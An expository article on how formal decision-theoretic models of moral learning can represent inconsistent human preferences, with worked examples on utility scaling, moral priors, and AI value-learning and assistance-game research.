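# Representing inconsistent human preferences in formal models of moral learning

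## Preferences, utility functions and the ways preferences can be inconsistent

A formal model of moral learning describes mathematically how a person's moral views can change for good reasons. For example, someone may come to think that eating meat is wrong, or that a promise to a dead friend still binds them. One family of models treats such a change as learning, in which the person finds evidence about a moral question they did not know the answer to. The mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should fit together when someone chooses. Decision theory usually starts from consistent preferences, but a real person's moral preferences conflict with one another, which makes them hard to represent in such a model.

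### Preferences and gambles

A preference is a judgement that ranks one outcome or option over another, and a person's choices may not match it. Someone who is indifferent between two options still has to take one, as the textbook chapter *Preference* points out, and someone may take an apple over a banana because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax. Some economists define preference by choice, but most philosophers do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The philosophers' usage is more useful for moral questions, since people often do what they rank lower.

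A gamble (or lottery) is a set of possible results with a probability attached to each. In Abram Demski's recursive definition, every outcome is a gamble, and so is any probability distribution over a finite set of gambles.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. To get the expected utility of a gamble, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

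EU = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

A gamble with a 3/4 chance of an outcome with utility 1 and a 1/4 chance of an outcome with utility 0 has an expected utility of 3/4. A utility function represents someone's preferences if they always rank gambles by expected utility.

### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the conditions under which such a function exists. These are the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms:

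- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Asked whether it is better to teach two more people to read or to help two more people reach the age of sixty, the person has an answer, even if the answer is "equally good".
- Transitivity: whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who would sooner save a life than cure blindness, and sooner cure blindness than mend a broken arm, would sooner save the life than mend the arm.
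- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third thing into two options does not change their order. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, nothing on tails" to "coffee on heads, nothing on tails".

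Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function represents a person's preferences in this way if, and only if, the preferences satisfy the axioms. (They also need the person to treat a gamble over gambles like a simple gamble with the same overall probabilities. Some textbooks count this as a fifth axiom.)

An example that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s shows the effect of a violation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses 100 numbered tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people switch, preferring 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. In terms of utility, the first preference means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),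 and the second means that it is smaller, so no assignment of utilities can fit both.

### What the numbers mean

The numbers in a utility function come from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then find the gamble between those two that the person considers exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

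The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, the same answer gives Bangkok a utility of 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the new function ranks every gamble just as the old one did. In general, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number a and adding a number b turns every expected utility EU into a × EU + b, which doesn't change the order of the gambles. So a person's preferences determine the utility function except for its scale and zero point.

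Temperature used to be in the same position. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. In the holiday example, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either utility scale (3/4 against 1/4, or 3 against 1).

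The 2013 essay *Pinpointing Utility* counts any other use of the numbers as an error. In its running example, a day as a whale is 500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day. This means that the person is indifferent between one sandwich for certain and a 1/500 chance of the day as a whale, not that anyone would want 500 sandwiches. If the person is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain, then a certain sunny day must be exactly as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale. A utility function is useful because it lets a few preferences between gambles determine many others.

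Utility functions cannot be used to compare how much two people value an outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same holiday preferences, and on a scale from 0 to 1 both give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Bangkok 0.75. Ana may still love Cardiff while Ben only dislikes it less than the alternatives. If one of them goes to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok, their utilities add up to 1.75, regardless of who goes where. Now rescale Ana's function so that Cardiff is 100 and Bangkok is 75. Her preferences are the same as before, but the total is now 100.75 if she gets Cardiff and only 76 if Ben does. The total therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The same problem arises when one person is torn between two moral views, each described by a separate utility function.

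### Five kinds of inconsistency

Anyone building a utility function for a human being is building it for a system that, according to *Pinpointing Utility*, "doesn't even currently have consistent preferences". Preferences are inconsistent when they conflict, so that no single utility function can represent them all. At least five kinds of conflict matter for moral views.

In a cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Cycles arise easily when several values are in play. Imagine an official who compares three plans for sharing out a scarce drug and prefers, in each pair, the plan that does better on two of three values:

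| Plan | Lives saved | Fairness | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | middle |
| B | middle | best | worst |
| C | worst | middle | best |

Plan A beats B on lives and promises, B beats C on lives and fairness, and C beats A on fairness and promises. The official's ranking goes round in a circle, although the ranking on each value is in perfect order. (The standard complaint against cycles is that a trader could charge such a person for every swap, round and round.)

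Preferences can also reverse when only the description of the options changes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other respondents read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble. The comparison is between two groups, but a person who would choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second ranks the same two prospects in opposite orders.

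Preferences can also reverse over time, even when the options are described in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example that many people would prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If their taste for immediate apples lasts, they will reverse the second preference when the fiftieth day comes. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted in the article *Parfit and the Russians*, describes a moral case. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document now that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent. His preferences may be perfectly consistent at each age, and conflict only when a single utility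 function has to represent his whole life.

A general principle can conflict with a judgement about a particular case. For example, someone might believe that nobody may kill an innocent person, whatever else is at stake, and also that it is fine to drive to a friend's wedding. The drive carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If avoiding such a death outranks every other good, even that chance outweighs the wedding, so the principle rules out the drive. The principle may be unfinished, since it was made for cases where death is certain and doesn't cover risks. Until the person extends it to risks, though, the principle and the judgement rank driving and staying home in opposite orders.

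The last kind involves a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. A malevolent person may prefer not to prefer evil actions. A more ordinary example is a parent who favours one child and wishes not to. This kind fits the definition of inconsistency less neatly than the others, because the two preferences have different objects. The parent's favouritism ranks treatments of the children, while the wish ranks ways of feeling about them. A utility function could describe the favouritism and leave out the wish. The two preferences conflict in the full sense once the wish counts as a reason to rank the treatments differently.

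How many inconsistencies one finds depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. In an example that *Preference* takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing is dull. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless "home, after turning down the mountains" counts as a different outcome from "home, after turning down Rome". Separating the two is reasonable here, since Maurice cares about cowardice. But if outcomes could always be separated in this way, every inconsistency could be explained away and the axioms would no longer rule anything out. The disease problem is harder to explain away than most, because both versions describe the same deaths with the same probabilities, and few people would want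 to argue that the wording matters morally.

### What is not inconsistency

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This violates the completeness axiom, but the person's preferences do not conflict with one another. Decision theorists often represent such a person by a set of utility functions, some of which rank the loss of the pyramids as worse and others the loss of the panda, and attribute to the person only the rankings that all the functions share. Inconsistent preferences cannot be represented this way, because no utility function fits them.

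The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. More thought or information would close the first kind in exactly one way. The second kind could close in several ways. The third kind cannot be closed, because the person has no common basis for comparing the two options. Moral dilemmas are often of this third kind.

Random error differs from the predictable shifts that Tversky and Kahneman found. A tired person who gives two answers to the same question may have made a slip, and slips go in either direction. Limits of perception can also look like inconsistency. If 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours. A drinker who dislikes sugar is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so the indifference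 is not transitive. A single utility function can still represent these preferences, with the added rule that the drinker notices a difference in utility only above some threshold.

People can disagree without any of them being inconsistent. If Ana ranks A above B and Ben ranks B above A, a separate utility function can represent each of them. But disagreement within a group can have the same mathematical structure as inconsistency within one person. If the three columns of the drug table stood for three voters, the official's cycle would be Condorcet's paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. This similarity has led philosophers since Plato to treat a divided mind as a small state. It also means that problems of voting can arise within one mind. Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining a person's rankings on separate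 values can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always produce a complete, transitive overall ranking.

### Bayesian updating

Models of moral learning also need a rule for changing beliefs. The standard rule is Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation. When a person becomes certain of some evidence, their new probability for each hypothesis should equal their earlier probability for that hypothesis given the evidence. The rule applies only if the person previously gave the evidence a nonzero probability.

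Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that a farm mistreats its hens, and an inspector then reports injured birds. The chance of such a report is 90% if the farm mistreats its hens and 30% if it does not. Out of 100 farms like this one, 20 mistreat their hens, and 18 of those would get the report. Of the other 80, 24 would get it too. So 18 of the 42 farms with such a report mistreat their hens, and the shopper's probability should rise from 20% to about 43%.

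The new belief can change a preference. Suppose the shopper gives eggs from well-kept hens a utility of 10, eggs from mistreated hens −20 and no eggs 0. Before the report, buying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the shopper prefers to buy. Afterwards it is about −2.9, so the shopper prefers to go without, although the utilities of the three outcomes haven't changed. Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of preference change works this way. It requires the values of fully described outcomes to stay fixed while beliefs change, but a person with inconsistent preferences has no such fixed values to begin with.

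## Treating a moral question as an unknown variable

The shopper who stopped buying eggs had learned something about a farm, but people also change what they eat after reading a philosophical argument that contains no new facts about farms. In 2013 an anonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed a way to treat both changes alike, outlined in a comment under *Pinpointing Utility*. The person adds the open moral question as a variable to their ontology, the set of variables and categories they use to describe the world, and extends their utility function to cover it. A change of moral view is then a change of belief about that variable. The post *Utility Quilting* (2013) gives the mathematics.

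### The extended outcome space

The model has these parts:

- O is the set of ordinary outcomes, such as eating a salad or eating a burger.
- M is the set of moral hypotheses. Each is one possible answer to the open question, together with the ranking of outcomes it implies. The moral variable is the unknown quantity whose value settles which hypothesis is correct.
- P(m) is the person's probability that hypothesis m is correct.
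- M × O is the extended outcome space, the set of all pairs of a moral hypothesis and an ordinary outcome. Two hypotheses and two meals make four pairs, one of which is "animals matter morally and I eat the burger".
- U is a single utility function over these pairs.

If we hold the hypothesis m fixed, U becomes an ordinary utility function over O, written U_m. It describes the preferences the person would have if they were certain of m. The functions for different hypotheses need not resemble each other.

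In practice people have to build U from its pieces. "What would I prefer if animals mattered?" is an easier question than "How good is each of the four pairs?" But the answers give separate utility functions, and each has its own arbitrary scale and zero point, as Ana's and Ben's had. To join them, we stretch and shift each one:

U(m, o) = k_m × U_m(o) + c_m

The positive number k_m is the scale factor, which expresses how much is at stake under m compared with the other hypotheses. The offset c_m raises or lowers every outcome under m by the same amount. An option that leads to outcome o then has this expected utility, where each sum runs over all the moral hypotheses:

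EU(o) = Σ P(m) × k_m × U_m(o) + Σ P(m) × c_m

The sum on the right doesn't contain o. It adds the same amount to every option, so we can drop it:

EU(o) = Σ P(m) × k_m × U_m(o)

We can also set one scale factor to 1, because that only fixes the unit for the whole function. Someone with ten hypotheses still has to find the other nine scale factors.

### Soup or bagel

*Utility Quilting* introduces the formula with a customer choosing between soup and a bagel for lunch. The customer prefers the soup if their teeth are sore and the bagel if not. They won't know whether their teeth are sore until the first bite, but they think there is a 30% chance. Under each hypothesis, the better meal gets a utility of 1 and the other gets 0.

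That isn't enough to order lunch. The customer also has to compare the harm of chewing a bagel with sore teeth to the disappointment of eating soup for no reason. Suppose the disappointment is a fifth as important, so that the scale factor is 1 for sore teeth and 1/5 for healthy ones:

EU(soup) = 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.30

EU(bagel) = 0.7 × 1/5 × 1 = 0.14

The customer should order the soup, although their teeth are probably fine. With equal scale factors, the bagel would have scored higher, 0.7 to 0.3.

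A scale factor of 1/5 means soup is the better order whenever the chance of sore teeth is above 1 in 6. Thresholds like this help people judge whether a scale factor is sensible. With a factor of 1, soup would be better only if sore teeth were more likely than not, and with a factor of 1/20, it would be better at any chance above 1 in 21. According to the post, 1/5 is reasonable for this lunch, while 1 and 1/20 are not.

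### Burger or salad

Now let the unknown variable be a moral one. Someone is choosing between a burger and a salad, and doesn't know whether animals matter morally. They think it 20% likely that animals do. If animals matter, the salad is better, and three times as much is at stake as when animals don't matter and the burger is merely tastier. The two columns in the middle of the table show the utilities after scaling:

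| Meal | If animals matter | If animals don't matter | EU when P = 0.2 | EU when P = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Burger | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

At first the burger scores 0.8 and the salad 0.6. Then the person comes across an argument that they would be twice as likely to find convincing if animals mattered as if they didn't. (Whether an argument can be evidence in this way is a separate question.) The odds that animals matter were 1 to 4, and the argument doubles them to 2 to 4, a probability of 1/3. The salad now scores 1.0 and the burger 0.67.

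The person's preference between the two meals has reversed, but the four utilities in the middle of the table haven't changed. The person still thinks animals probably don't matter. The preference switches at a 1/4 probability that they do.

The formula can also give the highest score to an option that is best under neither hypothesis. Suppose the menu also includes a cheese pizza that is 80% as good as the salad if animals matter and 70% as good as the burger if they don't. At the original probability of 0.2, the pizza scores 0.2 × 3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 1.04, which beats both other meals. Someone who acted only on the hypothesis they thought most likely would have chosen the burger, so the model accounts for a familiar kind of moral compromise that this simpler rule misses.

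### Is it really learning?

Anyone who watched only the meals would see someone pick a burger over a salad and later a salad over a burger. The post's writer gives a similar case in the comments. A father playing chess with his daughter tries to win for half the game, then starts making bad moves on purpose because she has mentioned that she has homework to do, and he wants her to finish early and in good spirits. His preferences look inconsistent to someone who sees only the board.

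One reader of *Utility Quilting* objected that this makes the model hard to test. Suppose two people both reverse a preference when an irrelevant option appears, one because the option happened to set off a train of thought that led them to update a moral belief, and the other because they are just inconsistent. The writer conceded that the two are probably indistinguishable from the outside, except that someone who is updating on evidence should have fewer large changes of mind as the evidence builds up. The same problem arises with Maurice's holidays, where a fine enough description of the outcomes could explain away any inconsistency. The writer replied that the model is meant for making decisions and designing systems, not for describing how people behave.

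A moral question may also not be an ordinary variable. Someone unsure whether their teeth are sore finds out at the first bite, but nothing comparable ever reveals whether animals matter. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* points out that someone who is certain of every relevant empirical fact may still wonder which consequences matter most, and concludes that such uncertainty is "not formally reducible to standard choice-theoretic uncertainty". To apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to the extended outcome space, a person needs preferences between gambles on pairs, such as a coin toss between "animals matter and I ate the burger" and "animals don't matter and I ate the salad". Nobody can offer that gamble, because no coin toss decides whether animals matter. People may not have preferences between such gambles, and the theorem applies only if they do. The formula may still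 be defensible, since maximising expected value across moral standards is a prominent proposal even among philosophers who reject the reduction.

### The same structure in AI value learning

The reader who asked how anyone could tell learning from inconsistency also suggested thinking of the model as two agents, one of which tries to satisfy the other's wishes but can only partly observe them. The writer found this "a bit funny" but more or less right. AI researchers have built models with the same structure, in which a machine learns what a human wants.

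Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions and learns which one is correct. A later summary, credited to Dewey, in *value loading*, states the rule. The agent picks the action a for which this sum is largest:

Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ P(C(u) | w) × u(w)

Here w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far, u is a candidate utility function, and C(u) means that u is the correct one. The outer sum runs over worlds and the inner one over utility functions. For example, if an AI trusts its programmers completely, then in a world where they have said that cake is better than death, the AI is certain that a utility function that ranks death above cake is wrong.

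*value learners and wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The correct utility function depends on where the owner is. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to the owner being at work, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected utility of 0.7. If the drone can check first, it will always deliver to the right place, so checking is worth up to 0.3. The agent values checking correctly because it evaluates each possible future using the beliefs it would hold in that future. The example also shows how close the two models are, since we could replace the drone's two utility functions with one over an extended outcome space that includes both the owner's location and the delivery.

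Dewey's rule has no separate scale factors, though. It uses the numbers in each utility function directly, so multiplying one function by 100 leaves its ranking unchanged but gives it a hundred times the influence. The probability that u is correct depends on the world, so it can also depend on what the agent does, which the 2013 model rules out.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter, θ, that only the human knows. Both also know the prior, the initial probability distribution over θ. The robot watches what the human does and updates its belief about θ. The paper proves that the two can play optimally even if the robot bases its actions only on its current belief and the current state of the world.

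In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, it can infer that θ is below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot should then act as if θ were that average. Ninety staples would be worth 75, fifty of each would be worth 50, and ninety paperclips would be worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

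A human who understands the robot can do better by teaching it. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1. But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while making one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. So the human should give up 0.02 to gain 4.1. People with an open moral question have no such teacher, because nobody in their situation knows the answer.

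| | *Utility Quilting* | Dewey | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | which moral hypothesis is correct | which utility function is correct | the human's reward parameter θ |
| Who knows it | nobody | depends on the case | the human |
| What counts as evidence | mainly arguments and thought experiments | the agent's observations | the human's actions |
| What sets the stakes | scale factors | the numbers in each utility function | the numbers in the reward function |

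Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games, and recent versions keep the hidden goal, the prior and the choice by expected reward but are much larger. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house the human had in mind. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A simulated human finished about 71% of the house in 200 actions when working alone, and about 80% in 158 actions with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what the user wants.

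The hidden goal can also be written as a sentence. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. Like the sandwich drone, it then works out whether a question is worth asking before it acts. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences. A system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

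Some of this work allows for human error. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the human act perfectly rationally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a version of the game in which the human has one utility function plus random noise. Noise can represent a tired person's mistakes, but it doesn't explain the official who ranked three drug plans in a circle, because that ranking wasn't a mistake.

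### What the model assumes

The 2013 model starts from moral hypotheses that are each consistent, and it represents a conflict within a person by dividing the person's views among several of them. In the drug example, the official might be unsure whether lives, fairness or promises are what matters. Under each hypothesis, the best plan scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. If the three hypotheses are equally likely and have equal scale factors, every plan scores 0.5 and the cycle becomes a tie. If the official thinks lives 40% likely and the others 30% each, plan A scores 0.55, B 0.50 and C 0.45. This ranking is consistent, but the probabilities and scale factors have reversed the official's earlier judgement that C was better than A, without any argument that this judgement was the mistaken one.

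It's also possible that the official isn't uncertain, because all three values matter and there is no fact about how to weigh them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to assistance games. If some values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, then the "true utility function" that the AI tries to estimate doesn't exist, and doubt about which utility function a person has is different from doubt about whether they have one. The 2013 model has the same problem. Its hypotheses' probabilities add up to 1, but "no utility function fits" can't be one of the hypotheses because it supplies no utilities to put into the formula. The LessWrong writer agreed that humans don't have utility functions.

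Even with consistent hypotheses, the formula needs scale factors, which the preferences under each hypothesis don't determine. If the stakes in the meat example had been 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the salad would have scored higher, 1.0 to 0.8, before the person heard any argument.

Dropping the offsets also assumes that actions don't change the moral facts. In the lunch example, suppose the customer can take a painkiller that cuts the chance of sore teeth from 30% to 10%, and that a day without sore teeth is better by 2 whatever they eat. With the offsets included, taking the painkiller and ordering the bagel scores 1.98, while the best choice without the painkiller scores 1.7. The shortened formula gives 0.18 and 0.30, so it ranks skipping the painkiller higher, because soup does more good to someone with sore teeth. Moral facts seem harder to change than whether someone has sore teeth.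 Breeding chickens that feel nothing would change a fact about chickens, but if suffering mattered before, it would still matter. If an action could change whether animals matter, the person would have to decide whether it is better overall that they do.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the probabilities of moral theories vary from one action to another. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The country is under blockade, and because the robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, they reduce the weight of utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

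An action can therefore score lower than another even when it is better according to every theory. Suppose one theory gives action A 10 points and action B 8, and another gives A 2 points and B 1. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.5 and 0.5 for B, A scores 2.8 and B scores 4.5. Szabo and Modgil see this as a sign that methods of combining theories need to take account of context. But the robot in their example is unsure about the blockade, which is a matter of ordinary fact. The 2013 model would include that doubt in the probabilities of the ordinary outcomes. The probabilities of the moral theories would then be the same for both actions, and an action that was better on every theory would always win.

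The restriction on actions has a counterpart in work on assistance games. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. They prove fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn if an adversary may choose the preferences in response to earlier rounds.

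The model also needs a fixed set of outcomes that all the hypotheses share. If one hypothesis is about suffering and another is about broken promises, the description of each outcome has to include both. Someone who describes lunch only by its taste and price can't state the hypothesis that animals matter. *Utility Quilting* admits that nobody has worked out such a set, or a complete list of consistent moral theories to go with it.

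Finally, the model needs a moral prior, a probability distribution that links the moral variables to things a person can observe. The meat example assumed that the argument was twice as likely to convince if animals mattered. AI researchers can often get a prior from the task itself. Laidlaw and colleagues took theirs from a collection of Minecraft houses, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual practice of assuming that both players know the prior. No similar collection of correct moral answers exists, and the 2013 post leaves the moral prior undefined. In the comment under *Pinpointing Utility*, the writer had already said that "preliminary moral philosophy" would be needed to force a person's incoherent values into the framework.

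## What counts as evidence about a moral variable

In the meat example, only the diner's moral prior made an argument count as evidence that animals matter. A moral prior assigns a probability to every combination of a moral hypothesis and an observation, and the argument itself can't supply those probabilities.

### The moral prior

Suppose the diner thinks there is a 60% chance of finding the argument convincing if animals matter, and a 30% chance if they don't. Their moral prior looks like this:

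| | Convincing | Not convincing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals matter | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Animals don't matter | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Once the diner finds the argument convincing, only the first column is left. It totals 0.36, and animals matter in 0.12 of that, which is 1/3.

A second diner also starts at 20% but thinks a well-written argument is equally likely to convince them whether or not its conclusion is true. The first column of their table contains 0.072 and 0.288, which also add up to 0.36. This diner gave the same probability to being convinced as the first diner did, but their probability that animals matter stays at 20% after a convincing argument.

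No observation can show which diner is right, because both gave the same probability to everything they could observe. A longer series of arguments wouldn't help, since for any moral prior there is another that makes the same predictions about every series of observations but treats none of them as evidence about morality. The shopper who worried about hens could check whether 90% of cruel farms have injured birds by visiting some cruel farms and counting, but the diners can't check their assumptions this way, because nobody can visit a sample of worlds in which animals matter.

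Observations can refute part of a moral prior. If the prior predicts that people who spend years studying animals will come to care more about them, and they don't, the prior was wrong about people. But it is still an assumption that what people come to care about is evidence of what matters.

### From "is" to "ought"

An older form of this problem is the is–ought gap. Statements about how things are cannot, by themselves, logically imply a statement about how things ought to be. *An Attempt at Preference Uncertainty Using VNM*, a 2013 LessWrong post that uses the same formula as *Utility Quilting*, accepts this but points out that people move from "is" to "ought" whenever they act on a moral intuition, which is only a physical fact about their minds.

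The post compares the gap to the problem of induction, since past observations don't logically imply anything about the future either. People deal with this by starting from a joint prior over observations and future events, which is arbitrary but seems good on reflection. The post proposes adding moral facts to the same distribution, so that learning values becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. The opinions of moral philosophers, for example, could then count as evidence.

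This is a good answer to someone who rejects moral evidence just because it falls short of proof, since they would have to reject weather forecasts too. It also preserves the gap between "is" and "ought", because the "ought" comes from the prior and not from facts alone. But the analogy fails when people have to choose between priors. If two people disagree about how often a bent coin lands heads, and neither has ruled anything out, a few thousand tosses will bring their estimates close together. The two diners, however, could hear arguments all their lives without their views getting any closer.

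In the comments, the post's writer suggests that we should also test a candidate utility function by the preferences it implies, so utilitarianism should be judged by its repugnant conclusions and not by its elegance. Someone could test a moral prior the same way, rejecting it if it led them to conclusions they couldn't accept on reflection. But this test relies on moral judgements, which conflict. The official who ranked three drug plans in a circle would reject different priors depending on which of the three comparisons they refused to give up. The post also leaves open whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories.

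### Felt reward as evidence about one's own values

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, suggest that the evidence for people's beliefs about their own values is reward, roughly the signals in the brain that make some experiences feel good and others bad. They start from the way people talk. Someone may say that they thought they wanted a thing but found it disappointing, or that they chased a goal for years and now think it was only a social script. Someone who says this seems to be correcting a belief about their own values.

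Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish:

1. The diner enjoys the taste. This is a positive reward, so they raise their estimate of how much they value escamoles.
2. Someone tells them that escamoles are ant larvae. They picture themselves eating squirming larvae and feel disgust, a negative reward, so they lower the estimate.
3. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. The diner feels nothing in particular, but already believes that they value health, so they raise the estimate by ordinary reasoning.
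4. Later the diner thinks about the disgust. They know that they react automatically against putting insects in their mouth, and would have felt disgusted whatever their values were. They partly undo the reduction from step 2.

In step 4, the diner "explains away" the disgust. Lorell compares this to finding wet pavement, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely than it seemed when you first saw the water.

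Suppose the diner thinks there is a 20% chance that escamoles really go against their values, in which case they would certainly feel disgust. They also think there is a separate 50% chance that they have an automatic aversion to insects, which would cause disgust 80% of the time even if escamoles were fine. When they feel disgust, their estimate that escamoles go against their values rises from 20% to 38%. If they then learn that they have the aversion, it falls to 24%.

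One reader of the post objected that a person who tries escamoles learns about escamoles, not about their own values, and that if they like the dish, it makes little sense to ask whether they always liked it. This reader also argued that someone who gives up a teenage ideal has changed, much as wine changes in a barrel, and that there is no need to assume a hidden value that stayed the same throughout. Another reader asked whether people's desires converge on anything, as the word "learning" suggests. The reply was that the post describes how the brain models the world, that the brain treats "my values" as something to find out about, and that whether such values exist is a separate question.

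A further objection resembles the problem of the two diners. Suppose someone loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. They could say that illness distorts their rewards, or that they value singing only when healthy, and both descriptions fit everything they will ever feel. People disagree in this way about whether they would want to enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences. The reader who objected to Wentworth and Lorell saw no evidence that could settle that disagreement.

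The reply compares values to the temperature of a gas, which is a useful quantity even though, in the standard model, someone who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly unsure of it. If two people draw different conclusions from the same rewards, the difference must lie in their priors, which are somehow built into their brains. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because the priors decide the whole answer in the dispute about the experience machine, whereas almost any reasonable prior gives nearly the same temperature for a gas.

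The follow-up post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives one account of what the variable refers to. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can learn things about him because many books and films consistently show the same boy. Similarly, a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes the person's rewards. For example, a rat that dislikes salt and then seeks it out when short of salt looks inconsistent, but a single value, keeping its body in balance, explains both reactions.

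This is an empirical claim and, as the post notes, it could be false. Someone whose rewards really did conflict would have no values in this sense to learn about. So the account can't assume that an inconsistent person has consistent underlying values, but has to find them in the person's rewards.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, turns the idea into a formal model. A hidden parameter θ fixes what the agent is really trying to achieve, and rewards are noisy observations of it, as signals from the eye are observations of distance. If the agent's model is right and the signals don't systematically mislead, its beliefs settle on the true θ. If θ stands for healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, they may never get there. The agent can correct for sugar if it already knows that sweetness misleads, as the escamoles diner knew about insects. But it has no second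 way of seeing θ, so that knowledge also depends on a prior.

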